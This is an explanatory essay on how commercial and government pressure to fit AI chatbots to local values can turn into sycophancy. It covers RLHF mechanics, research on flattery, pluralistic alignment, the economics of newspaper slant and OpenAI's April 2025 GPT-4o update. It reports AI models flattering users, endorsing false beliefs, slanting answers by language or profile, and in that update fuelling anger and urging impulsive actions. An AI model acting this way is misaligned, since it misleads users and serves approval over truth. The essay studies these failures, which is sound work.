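# Commercial pressure to fit AI models to local values, and the risk of flattery

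## What it means to fit a model's values to a market

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue the text it receives. A few companies build the strongest models and sell them worldwide, including in countries whose citizens disagree about borders, religion and the family. Localization means adapting a product to the language, laws and norms of a country or region. Software firms have long localized spelling and date formats. Localizing a chatbot involves more than this, because people ask chatbots what happened, who was right and how to live.

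OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) reports that governments keep asking for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state controls or that suits its language, laws and priorities, and that few of them can build a leading model alone. At the time, OpenAI was piloting a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that follows the local curriculum. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) describes a version for the United Arab Emirates that OpenAI was reportedly building with the Abu Dhabi conglomerate G42 to suit local dialect, culture and law.

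Fitting a model to a curriculum is a simpler case than value tuning, in which a company trains or instructs a model to answer moral and political questions in line with a chosen set of values. Many of these questions are contested, meaning that informed people disagree on them because their values or political loyalties differ. A company that wants customers everywhere has a reason to give the customers in each market answers they will like. Value tuning can then become sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the facts or arguments warrant.

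### Where a company can change an answer

The deepest layer is the training text. In pretraining, the longest stage, a model learns largely from web text, so its picture of a country depends on who wrote about that country and in which language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million state media articles, shows how much such text can differ. Russian state outlets refer to Sergey Aksyonov, who runs Crimea, by an official title, while Ukrainian ones call him the head of a "puppet government". Such differences do reach models. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in 2026, found media scripted by the Chinese state in training datasets. When the researchers trained an open model further on that material, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more positive.

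This can happen without anyone at the AI company intending it. But a company can also choose its training text on purpose, especially in supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns to behave as an assistant from example questions and answers. Preference training usually follows, and trains the model to produce answers that human raters or users score highly.

Changing a model's system prompt requires no training. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer gives the model before the user's first message. A company could keep one for each country and rewrite it in an afternoon. The prompt can also include notes about the individual user. OpenAI has promised that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity.

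Filters are separate programs around the model that inspect a question or a draft answer and block or replace it. Euronews (2026) reported that Russia's chatbot censored itself in a test by the group Policy Genome, which was built on Russian propaganda narratives. Either a filter or training can produce that behaviour, and outsiders seldom learn which one caused it. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested seven American and Chinese models and warn that providers may add instructions and filters that a client never sees. Their results therefore describe the product, which may differ from the model inside it.

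### From a rater's click to a habit

Preference training starts with pairs of answers. Suppose a parent writes that sugar makes children hyperactive and that every birthday party proves it. The model drafts two replies. Reply A agrees, compliments the parent's eye for detail and offers tips for cutting down on sweets. Reply B explains that controlled trials have found no such effect and that the party itself is the more likely cause. A rater picks A, which is friendlier and matches what the rater has always heard.

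One click teaches little. Companies collect many thousands of them and train a second program, the reward model, to predict them. It gives every answer a score $r$. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If 60 of 100 raters pick A, its score settles about 0.41 above that of B.

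The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying far from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. Engineers call the whole process reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out that, in the ideal case, the final probability of an answer equals its original probability times $e^{\beta r}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Here $r$ is the answer's score from the reward model and $\beta$ is how hard the company trains.

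Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model, whichever reply they prefer. Under that formula, a model that starts out agreeing with the parent on the sugar question 30% of the time will agree 39% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 77% of the time at $\beta = 5$, although only 60% of raters preferred reply A. If 60 of the 100 raters had picked reply B instead, training at $\beta = 5$ would have cut agreement to 5%.

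The habit also spreads to topics other than sugar, because training adjusts the same weights that the model uses for every other question. If winning replies tend to match what the user already believed, training rewards agreement itself. Shapira and colleagues stress that this bias need not favour either side of a debate. Raters who reward agreement with whoever is asking will reward a pro-government answer to one user and an anti-government answer to the next. The result is tailored sycophancy, in which people get different answers to the same question because of what the model knows or infers about them or their market.

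Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. They took factual questions that included such a belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with the models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers then picked answers by score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

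### How much of it comes from the raters

Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that models tend to repeat the political or philosophical views users express when introducing themselves. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, extended this to five commercial and open assistants, which praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it and less when the user claimed to dislike it. They also analysed 15,000 of the paired answers that Anthropic had collected from raters. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also helped. The preference model (their name for a reward model) behind Claude 2 usually scored a helpful correction above persuasive flattery, but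 on the hardest misconceptions it scored the flattery higher 45% of the time.

The early evidence did not fully support many researchers' conclusion that raters cause sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) point out that Perez's large models already agreed with users before RLHF, which neither added to the tendency nor removed it. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), a model that had just undergone instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, repeated the user's opinion 26% more often than its base version.

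In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three open models through every stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yao and colleagues distinguished two forms of sycophancy. Every base model they tested deferred to claims in the question, but giving up a correct answer when the user objected was mostly absent in base models and appeared by the fine-tuning stage. This second finding conflicts with Yang's, whose base models dropped correct answers in 59–78% of cases. However, the tests differed, as Yang's team escalated to arguments and citations, while Yao's objected without giving a reason.

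Raters also seem to prefer agreeable answers less strongly than the standard account implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), examined three public sets of human ratings. In Anthropic's set, the winning answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, with ties making up the rest. In a set with annotators from five countries, the gap was only 1.5 points. The preference varied greatly with the raters and their instructions. When a user made a false moral or interpersonal claim, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while the five-country annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A company that hires raters country by country is therefore also choosing how much agreement to reward.

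These results come from public data and mostly from small open models, and companies keep their training methods secret. A company that trains heavily on users' thumbs-up ratings could well see a larger effect. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of giving too much weight to short-term feedback in its April 2025 GPT-4o update. Still, a company that cleaned up its ratings but not its example answers would probably release a sycophantic model.

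### What the word covers

Researchers who measure sycophancy don't agree on what it is. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five approaches to measuring it, including giving the model a user's biography, asking "Are you sure?" and putting misleading words in a query. Each approach rests on a different idea of sycophancy, so the results are hard to compare. None of the studies reviewed measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Biography tests can also count ordinary personalization as flattery. Without evidence from users, Batzner and colleagues would prefer a plainer term such as "agreeableness bias".

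Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, sort flattery by what the model endorses: the user's facts (informational), judgements (cognitive) or feelings (affective). They add that a model, unlike a human flatterer, doesn't want anything. Any commercial motive for a model's flattery therefore belongs to the company behind it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer the most usable test of sycophancy, which counts only inappropriate agreement. Their grader, a language model, labels the user's claim before it judges the reply. The reply should correct refuted claims but not valid ones, and claims of faith or value get a separate label so that the grader doesn't have to treat them as true or false. The grader matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. It can't determine how far a model should go along with a user on a contested question. The neutral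 term for going along in such cases is accommodation, a measured shift of the answer toward the user's actual or presumed view. An experiment can detect accommodation, but calling it sycophancy also requires a judgement about what the facts or arguments warranted.

### Country, language and person

Developers can tailor a model to a country, a language or an individual, and these can easily require different values. For example, a Turkish speaker in Berlin lives under German law and may despise both the German and Turkish governments.

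Laws, licences and government contracts are set by country, and a company can usually tell a user's country from their account or network address. The user's language is evident from the message itself, so a model's answers can vary with it even if nobody decided they should. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* reports more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Models also infer the country from the language. When Wang and Suresh asked about taxes or unemployment insurance without naming a country, questions in Chinese more often drew answers about China's rules, which are of little use to a Chinese speaker living in Toronto.

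A model can tailor its answers to an individual user by drawing on saved memories, past conversations or a profile. It can then give different answers to a loyalist and a dissident who live on the same street. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points across 14 models.

### One question, two countries

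A user in Delhi might ask a model "Whose is Kashmir?" in Hindi, and a user in Lahore might ask the same question in Urdu. India and Pakistan each govern part of the region and claim land that the other holds, and China controls a further part. A plain answer would give both users these facts, which are a matter of record, and each side's case on who should control the region, which is contested.

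In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) asked the models of the day who owned each of 251 disputed territories, using the languages of the claimants. In their example, Ceuta, a Spanish city on the African coast, was assigned to Spain when the question was in Spanish and to Morocco when it was in Arabic. They argue that adapting to cultural norms may be desirable, but that rival claims to land are mutually exclusive.

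A company could adapt the plain answer on Kashmir in five ways.

| Adaptation | What the two users read | Change of substance? |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The same account in Hindi and in Urdu | No |
| Legal notice | The same account, plus a line on national rules about maps of the border | No |
| Omission | An account without the other country's case | Yes |
| Local majority's view as fact | Kashmir is India's (Delhi); Kashmir is Pakistan's (Lahore) | Yes |
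| Endorsement of the user's own view | Whatever the user has signalled, including that Kashmir should be independent | Yes |

Even translation can introduce bias. The part of Kashmir that Pakistan governs around Muzaffarabad is called "Azad" (free) Kashmir in Pakistan and "Pakistan-occupied" Kashmir in India, so a model that uses the customary local name favors one side even if its claims about who governs what stay the same.

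Omission is harder to spot than a false statement because every remaining sentence can be true. It produces slant, the difference between what an answer says and what the evidence supports. OpenAI's rule for ChatGPT is that localization may affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. Where the law forces a removal, each response must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. The user still has less information, but at least knows what to look for elsewhere.

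The models in the last two rows give most people in Delhi the same answer, but they differ in what they tell the minority. A model that states the majority's view as fact contradicts a Delhi user who favours independence, so it pleases the market or the government but not that user. A model that endorses each user's own view pleases every user but may well annoy the government. An outsider who sees only that a typical Indian user is told "India" can't tell which kind of model this is, or whom the company meant to please.

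There are four competing views of that pressure. The first is that companies owe their users models that fit local values. The second is that competition for users turns this fitting into flattery, because people come back to the chatbot that agrees with them. The third is that competition will discourage flattery, because customers will leave a product whose answers they cannot rely on. The fourth is that governments drive local tuning more than users do, because governments decide who may sell in their markets.

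## The case for fitting models to local values

Defenders of local tuning argue that useful advice always rests on somebody's values. If a nurse in Osaka asks how to tell her father that she won't move home to look after him, a useful reply has to take some view of duty, frankness and what parents may expect. A company that gives her the same advice it would give a nurse in Ohio is still applying whichever values the training text and the raters happened to supply. Defenders therefore see fitting the model to Japan as ordinary good service. OpenAI describes its aim in similar terms, saying that to be useful in a country, AI has to respect local law, speak with local accents and reflect "cultural norms and values".

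### How American is an unadapted model?

In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) measured how closely AI models' default values match those of different countries. They gave eight models a 24-question survey that the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede helped design for comparing national cultures. It asks, for example, how much job security matters and how often subordinates fear to contradict their boss. Each model took the survey 50 times, on a setting that makes its answers vary as much as possible. Luther and Brown converted the average answers into scores on six dimensions, including individualism and acceptance of unequal power, then added up the six gaps between each model's scores and a country's published scores. A total of zero would be a perfect match.

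In the baseline run, the system prompt told the model only that it was an average person answering a survey question. In the other runs it named a country, as in "an average person from Japan". These are GPT-5's distances from the country in each row:

| Country | No country named | That country named |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 87 | 83 |
| India | 187 | 128 |
| Iran | 202 | 203 |
| France | 205 | 159 |
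| China | 237 | 181 |
| Japan | 255 | 253 |

Without an instruction, GPT-5 was about 15 points per dimension away from the United States and more than 40 away from Japan. Naming the country cut the total distance across all six by about 14%. (Luther and Brown give 16.7% because they divide by the new, smaller total.) Nearly all of the reduction came from India, France and China.

The instruction changed GPT-5's Japanese answers a lot. Its individualism score dropped from 78 to −4, but other scores moved away from Japan's, so the total distance from Japan's scores hardly changed. The Japanese, Iranian, Indian and Chinese versions of GPT-5 all scored between 84 and 101 on acceptance of unequal power and between −4 and 13 on individualism. GPT-5 seems to have used one generic non-Western profile for all four countries. Its Iranian answers were even closer to China's real scores than its Chinese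 answers were.

Models tend to have an American default, but not all do. Five of the eight were closest to the United States, while GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran. The survey also covers work and private life but not abortion, elections or borders, and few people ask a chatbot to impersonate an average citizen when they consult it.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read requests closer to everyday chatbot use and picked their favourite of four replies. The researchers had chosen most of the replies to differ in how secular or traditional they were, and in whether they stressed personal autonomy or security. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all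 their scores were both secular and autonomy-minded, compared with only 41% of the participants' preference scores.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want one that doesn't mention it. A company that offers religious comfort to a religious user has probably helped, and it hasn't misled anyone. The argument for adaptation looks almost obvious in cases like this.

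### What states and users ask for

South Korea has gone furthest in acting on the demand for local AI. Its "AI for All" programme will give all 51 million residents a free chatbot without usage limits and AI agents that handle public services. It launches on 15 December 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026). Three groups of companies, led by the telecoms firms SK Telecom and KT and the messaging company Kakao, will run it.

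*'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (Nam, 2026) reports that at least half of the models in each service under the programme must be Korean foundation models whose makers trained them independently. Operators must also give at least 30% of the service's model usage to Korean models from other companies. Naver, which runs the country's largest mobile platform and has its own model, stayed out. It was reportedly worried about the tight timeline and about having to use other firms' models (Nam, 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*).

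*Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* (Koh, 2026), the government's own account, says the programme aims to reduce reliance on foreign AI and narrow the digital divide. It complains that foreign companies can raise prices or end a service whenever they like. *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (Haggard, 2026) calls the programme an industrial policy bet, meant to give the country a second source of growth beside memory chips. None of these aims involves making a chatbot's opinions more Korean.

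Demand elsewhere is just as mixed. *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) finds that European governments mostly want to keep personal data at home, that the Middle East and much of Asia want a local industry, and that smaller economies fear a foreign supplier could cut them off. Some of the demand is for models that work in local languages. The founder of Votee AI, a Hong Kong company with a Cantonese model, points out that schools, hospitals and police there work in Cantonese, so AI that can't handle it is of little use to them.

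Building a model locally doesn't guarantee local values either. In Luther and Brown's baseline run, the two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were further from China's scores than any of the other six models. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues describe regional models as often "fluent but foreign", meaning that they have learned the local language but still give answers that reflect American values.

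OpenAI's Estonian pilot, which covers teaching approaches as well as the curriculum, shows how much a model can be adapted without touching politics. A student revising for an Estonian exam is better off with help that follows the Estonian syllabus, and that help needn't take a side on any contested question.

There is strong evidence that states want local AI, but less that ordinary users want local values. Nam reports that about 23 million South Koreans already use generative AI, and that most rely on foreign services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They might prefer a chatbot with more Korean values, but they may care more about getting a good answer.

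### Pluralistic alignment

Researchers who want models to serve people with different values call their field pluralistic alignment. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things a developer might want, and the nurse's question shows how much they differ.

Under Overton pluralism, the model lays out all the reasonable answers, such as moving home, paying for care, or sharing the work with a brother. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Under steerable pluralism, someone chooses a perspective, such as Buddhist ethics or the outlook of rural Japan, and the model answers faithfully from it. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of Japanese adults would tell her to move home, the model would say so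 in 60% of its replies.

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey and odd in a chatbot, since the nurse gets a single reply and the percentages do nothing for her. Localization usually relies on steering. A developer can steer with one line in a system prompt, as Luther and Brown did, and GPT-5's Japanese answers show how badly that can go. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, therefore insist on comparing the steered model with real people from the group in question. They measure success as

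$$\text{gain} = d_{\text{default}} - d_{\text{steered}}$$

where $d_{\text{default}}$ is how far the model's default answers lie from the ones the group really gives, and $d_{\text{steered}}$ is how far its steered answers lie from them. A positive result means that steering brought the model closer to the group. If Luther and Brown's totals serve as the distance, GPT-5 scores about 47 for France, 3 for Japan and −1 for Iran.

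Overton pluralism seems well suited to contested questions, but it depends on who decides what is reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The second condition could let in a popular falsehood. They acknowledge the risk of false balance and suggest stating how much support each answer has. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to train a single small model to give several perspectives. An earlier system needed a group of specialised models and another model to merge their answers.

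### Preferences from more countries

Every kind of pluralism requires developers to find out what people prefer. Kirk and colleagues built *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) from the ratings of 1,500 English-speaking participants, including samples that match the census populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers encouraged conversations about values and controversies, and linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. A developer can therefore see which people liked an answer and train on the ratings of a particular group, which isn't possible with anonymous ratings.

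PRISM has gaps. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, note that its participants came from 75 countries but more than 40% were from the United States or the United Kingdom. Zhang and colleagues found that raters can choose only among the replies they are shown. If all the replies to a grieving user are secular, the ratings can't show that some raters wanted a religious one. As a result, standard training methods failed to learn traditional or security-minded preferences from PRISM.

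To fix this, Zhang and colleagues asked a single model for four replies "that represent diverse values". The share of sets that included a traditional reply rose from 15% with ordinary sampling to 60% with the new prompt. They used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. The dataset gives developers a better chance of learning preferences that today's models rarely express.

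PLURAL covers more countries by using survey answers instead of raters. Agarwal and colleagues took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in a large international values survey. A language model turned each respondent's answers into everyday dilemmas, with one reply that fitted the person's values and one that didn't. This produced about 500,000 synthetic examples, which a developer can use to tune a model to one country. When the researchers did this with a small Llama model for five countries, its average error against a separate study of national cultures was up to 27.7% lower than with the other methods they tried. In blind comparisons, evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the tuned models' answers more representative of their country's values.

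In PLURAL, Agarwal and colleagues kept survey questions about what people ought to do and dropped those about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair. This choice matters a great deal for the argument about flattery, because a company that followed the same rule could teach a model that many Indians put family before leisure without teaching it any view on whether India's elections are fair.

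### Who speaks for a region?

The case for fitting models to local values assumes that the people of a country share a set of values, which Zhang and colleagues' survey calls into question. In each of the five countries surveyed, including the United States, a substantial share of people fell into each combination of secular or traditional and autonomy-minded or security-minded. A company that tunes a model to "Brazilian values" must therefore choose which Brazilians' values to use.

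Defenders of fitting models to local values can answer that a model left alone also favours some people over others, and that nobody chose those people. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the default is neutral, but it gives a company no basis for deciding whom to listen to.

The government is the easiest party to consult about local values, and it is often the customer. In a country like Estonia, where voters can remove the government and parents can read the curriculum, a ministry has a decent claim to decide what a school chatbot teaches. The claim is much weaker where elections don't decide who rules, as in the United Arab Emirates, which reportedly wants its own ChatGPT. It is also weaker outside the classroom, because winning an election doesn't entitle a party to decide what citizens hear about its record.

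Surveys let a company bypass the government and ask the public directly, and PLURAL shows that this can work. But a survey average favours the majority. Agarwal and colleagues asked their evaluators which answer was more typical of the country, not which one they agreed with, so a Brazilian atheist could correctly pick an answer she would strongly dislike receiving. An accurate average can also hide large errors about the groups within a country. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where one picks option A 80% of the time and the other picks it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' answers is badly wrong about both but still matches the national figure of 50%.

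Sorensen and colleagues suggest treating the public as a jury, with an explicit rule for combining its members' ratings. One family of rules amounts to scoring an answer that $n$ people rate $r_1, \dots, r_n$ as

$$M_p = \sqrt[p]{\frac{r_1^p + r_2^p + \dots + r_n^p}{n}}$$

At $p = 1$ this is the plain average. As $p$ falls, the least satisfied people count for more, and at $p = 0$ the rule becomes the geometric mean. Suppose 100 people rate two answers out of ten. The first states the majority's view, and 80 people give it a 9 while 20 give it a 1. The second sets out both views, and everyone gives it a 6. The majority's answer scores higher on the plain average, by 7.4 to 6, but the balanced answer scores higher on the geometric mean, by 6 to 5.8. Ordinary preference training aims at the average rater, so it falls near $p = 1$, whether or not the company intended that.

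Paying users are yet another group. The South Korean government estimates that 44.5% of the population uses generative AI, so a company that learned Korean values from its users' ratings would get no ratings from the rest and would count heavy users many times over. The defenders' case depends on representative samples like those of Zhang and colleagues, which thumbs-up clicks can't replace.

The defenders' best answer on minorities is to combine the approaches by adapting language, examples and manners to the country and setting out the range of views that people there hold on contested questions. The nurse in Osaka would get advice that takes her father's expectations seriously and also mentions that many Japanese daughters stay where they are. The proposal is attractive, but researchers have barely tested it. Wu and Bodhwani found 17 instances of work on steering models toward countries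 or matching national survey results, and none that met their criteria for checking whether a model covers the range of views within a country.

Users could also correct a poor local default by telling the model what they believe. Sorensen and colleagues favour letting people steer a model toward many perspectives within an acceptable range. Such steering would protect the Brazilian atheist from her neighbours' values, but it would also give the company a record of what each user wants to hear.

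## The case that competition rewards flattery

A company that records what each user wants to hear can also use that record to please them, and its rivals can do the same. Economists studied this problem in newspapers well before it arose with chatbots. Many expected competition to make news more accurate, because readers would drop a paper that misinformed them. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) showed that this depends on what readers want. If they want only information, even a monopoly reports the facts without slant, and competition only lowers the paper's price. If they also enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, papers slant the news toward those beliefs, even when they compete.

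The newspapers in their model slant the news by leaving out facts, as a chatbot can. In one example, unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", quotes a gloomy economist and leaves out the earlier rate. Another runs "Turnaround in Sight", quotes a cheerful strategist and mentions the small increase but not the current rate.

Leaving aside the paper's price and the fixed value of having a paper at all, Mullainathan and Shleifer's formula for a reader's satisfaction is

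$$U = -cs^2 - k(d+s-b)^2$$

Here $d$ is what the evidence supports, $s$ is the slant the paper adds and $b$ is what the reader believes, so the paper prints $d+s$. The first term is the reader's dislike of distortion, with strength $c$. The second is the discomfort of reading something that differs from $b$, and $k$ measures the taste for confirmation. Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives the slant this reader likes best:

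$$s^* = \frac{k(b-d)}{c+k}$$

If $c$ and $k$ are equal, the reader is happiest with a report halfway between the evidence and their own belief. If $k$ is zero, the reader wants no slant.

When all readers share a belief, a monopoly paper chooses this slant. Two competing papers choose it too, because a paper that moved closer to the facts would lose its readers to the other. Competition lowers the price but doesn't change the slant. When readers disagree, competition can make the slant worse. A single paper that serves everyone slants toward the middle of the range of beliefs, while two papers split the market and slant toward points one and a half times as extreme as the most extreme readers' beliefs. Each paper loses some readers by moving apart, but both can charge more because fewer people are tempted to switch. A reader who buys both can still piece together the facts, because each paper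 prints what the other omits.

### Evidence from American newspapers

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, tested whether real newspapers follow their readers. They studied 433 American dailies with about three quarters of the country's daily circulation. To avoid relying on opinions about a paper's slant, they identified the 1,000 phrases that best separated the two parties in the 2005 record of speeches in Congress. For the tax on inherited wealth, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro then counted these phrases in each paper's news coverage and scored the paper by how closely its language resembled that of a Republican or a Democrat.

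Newspapers in more Republican areas used more Republican language. Readers' politics accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in measured slant, and ownership for about 4%, which was too little to distinguish from zero. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that about 63% of the variation is noise in the index, so readers' politics may explain about half of the real differences between newspapers.

Readers might have picked up their politics from the newspaper, so Gentzkow and Shapiro also predicted each area's politics from its church attendance, which a newspaper is unlikely to change, and got a similar result. Within a single local market, right-leaning papers also sold relatively better in postal areas where a larger share of political donors gave to Republicans. From the sales figures, they estimated the slant that would earn each paper the most money, and the average paper was already close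 to it. Moving one standard deviation away would cost a paper an estimated 18% or so of its profit before fixed costs, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

This is good evidence that publishers give readers what they like, but weaker evidence about competition, because few of these newspapers had a rival in the same city. The index also compares newspapers only with each other, so it can't show that a newspaper whose language matches its readers' is less accurate. The same pattern would appear if readers wanted accuracy but judged it by how well a newspaper fitted their existing beliefs.

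### From a regional slant to a personal one

Suppose a chatbot company serves a region divided over a currency reform. The evidence shows that the reform made no difference, so $d = 0$, but 70% of people believe it did a lot of good (+4) and 30% believe it did a lot of harm (−4). Everyone dislikes distortion as much as they enjoy confirmation, so $c = k = 1$.

| Answer | Slant | Majority's satisfaction | Minority's satisfaction | Average |
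|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unslanted | 0 | −16 | −16 | −16 |
| Best single slant for the region | 0.8 | −10.88 | −23.68 | −14.72 |
| Majority's favourite slant, for everyone | 2 | −8 | −40 | −17.6 |
| Personal slant for each user | 2 or −2 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

Putting the region's average belief, 1.6, into the formula for the preferred slant gives 0.8. Mullainathan and Shleifer prove that this slant produces the highest average satisfaction possible from a single report. It may not produce the highest profit, because a newspaper that charges one price has to consider the readers closest to leaving. But a company that trains its chatbot on everyone's pooled ratings is trying to maximize something close to average satisfaction.

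Regional tailoring is rather poor business. It raises average satisfaction by only 1.28 points and leaves the minority much less satisfied than the plain answer did. If everything else about the chatbot is worth 20 points to each user, the minority would abandon a chatbot that gave the regional answer but keep using one that gave the plain answer. Giving everyone the majority's favourite slant is worse on average than giving the plain answer. Giving each user their own preferred slant raises the average by 8 points and drives nobody away.

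The same result holds for other numbers. If $\bar{b}$ is the region's average belief, the gains over an unslanted answer are

$$\text{gain from the best regional slant} = \frac{k^2}{c+k}(\bar{b}-d)^2$$

$$\text{further gain from personal slants} = \frac{k^2}{c+k}\,\mathrm{Var}(b)$$

The second gain grows with the variance of people's beliefs, so personal tailoring is most profitable on the questions that divide a region most. If the region were split evenly over the reform, the best regional slant would be zero and only personal slants would benefit the company. A company that fits its chatbot to a country therefore has a commercial reason to go further and fit it to each user.

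Newspapers could rarely tailor their slant to each reader. Mullainathan and Shleifer note that a monopolist with two papers would aim each at a different taste. But a separate edition for every reader would have been too expensive, and the publisher wouldn't have known what to put in it. A chatbot already writes a new answer to each question, so changing the slant costs almost nothing. Saved memories and earlier messages give the company a good idea of what the user believes.

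The answers are also private. Anyone can pick up a rival newspaper, but a supporter of the currency reform won't normally see what the same chatbot told her neighbour. She could ask another company's chatbot, but if it also knows her views, it may well give her the same slant. Once companies can tailor answers to individuals, each user is in effect a market with a single belief. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, competing firms in such a market all choose the slant that the customer prefers.

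This argument depends on users liking answers that confirm their beliefs, and in American politics that preference may be weak. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports a survey, conducted with the political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, in which Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers above slanted ones. People who like a little confirmation could still give those ratings, because under the formula a reader prefers an unslanted answer to one with more than twice their preferred slant. Mullainathan and Shleifer add that their results would be the same if slanting hurt the firm's reputation instead of annoying the reader.

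### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best evidence of this pressure inside an AI company comes from an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company made the update. Engineers tested several changes separately and then combined them. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. This update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

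The new signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

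The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that OpenAI tested a handful of candidate versions on users, who preferred the answers from one that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it every day.

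Some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts. According to a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, the team found that HH felt off because it did too much to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the Times that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. OpenAI accepts that it chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and that this was "the wrong call". It had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

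The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT's most vocal users hated the new version almost at once. One of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more worrying behaviour, including fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

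That version, called GG, had a similar fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating.

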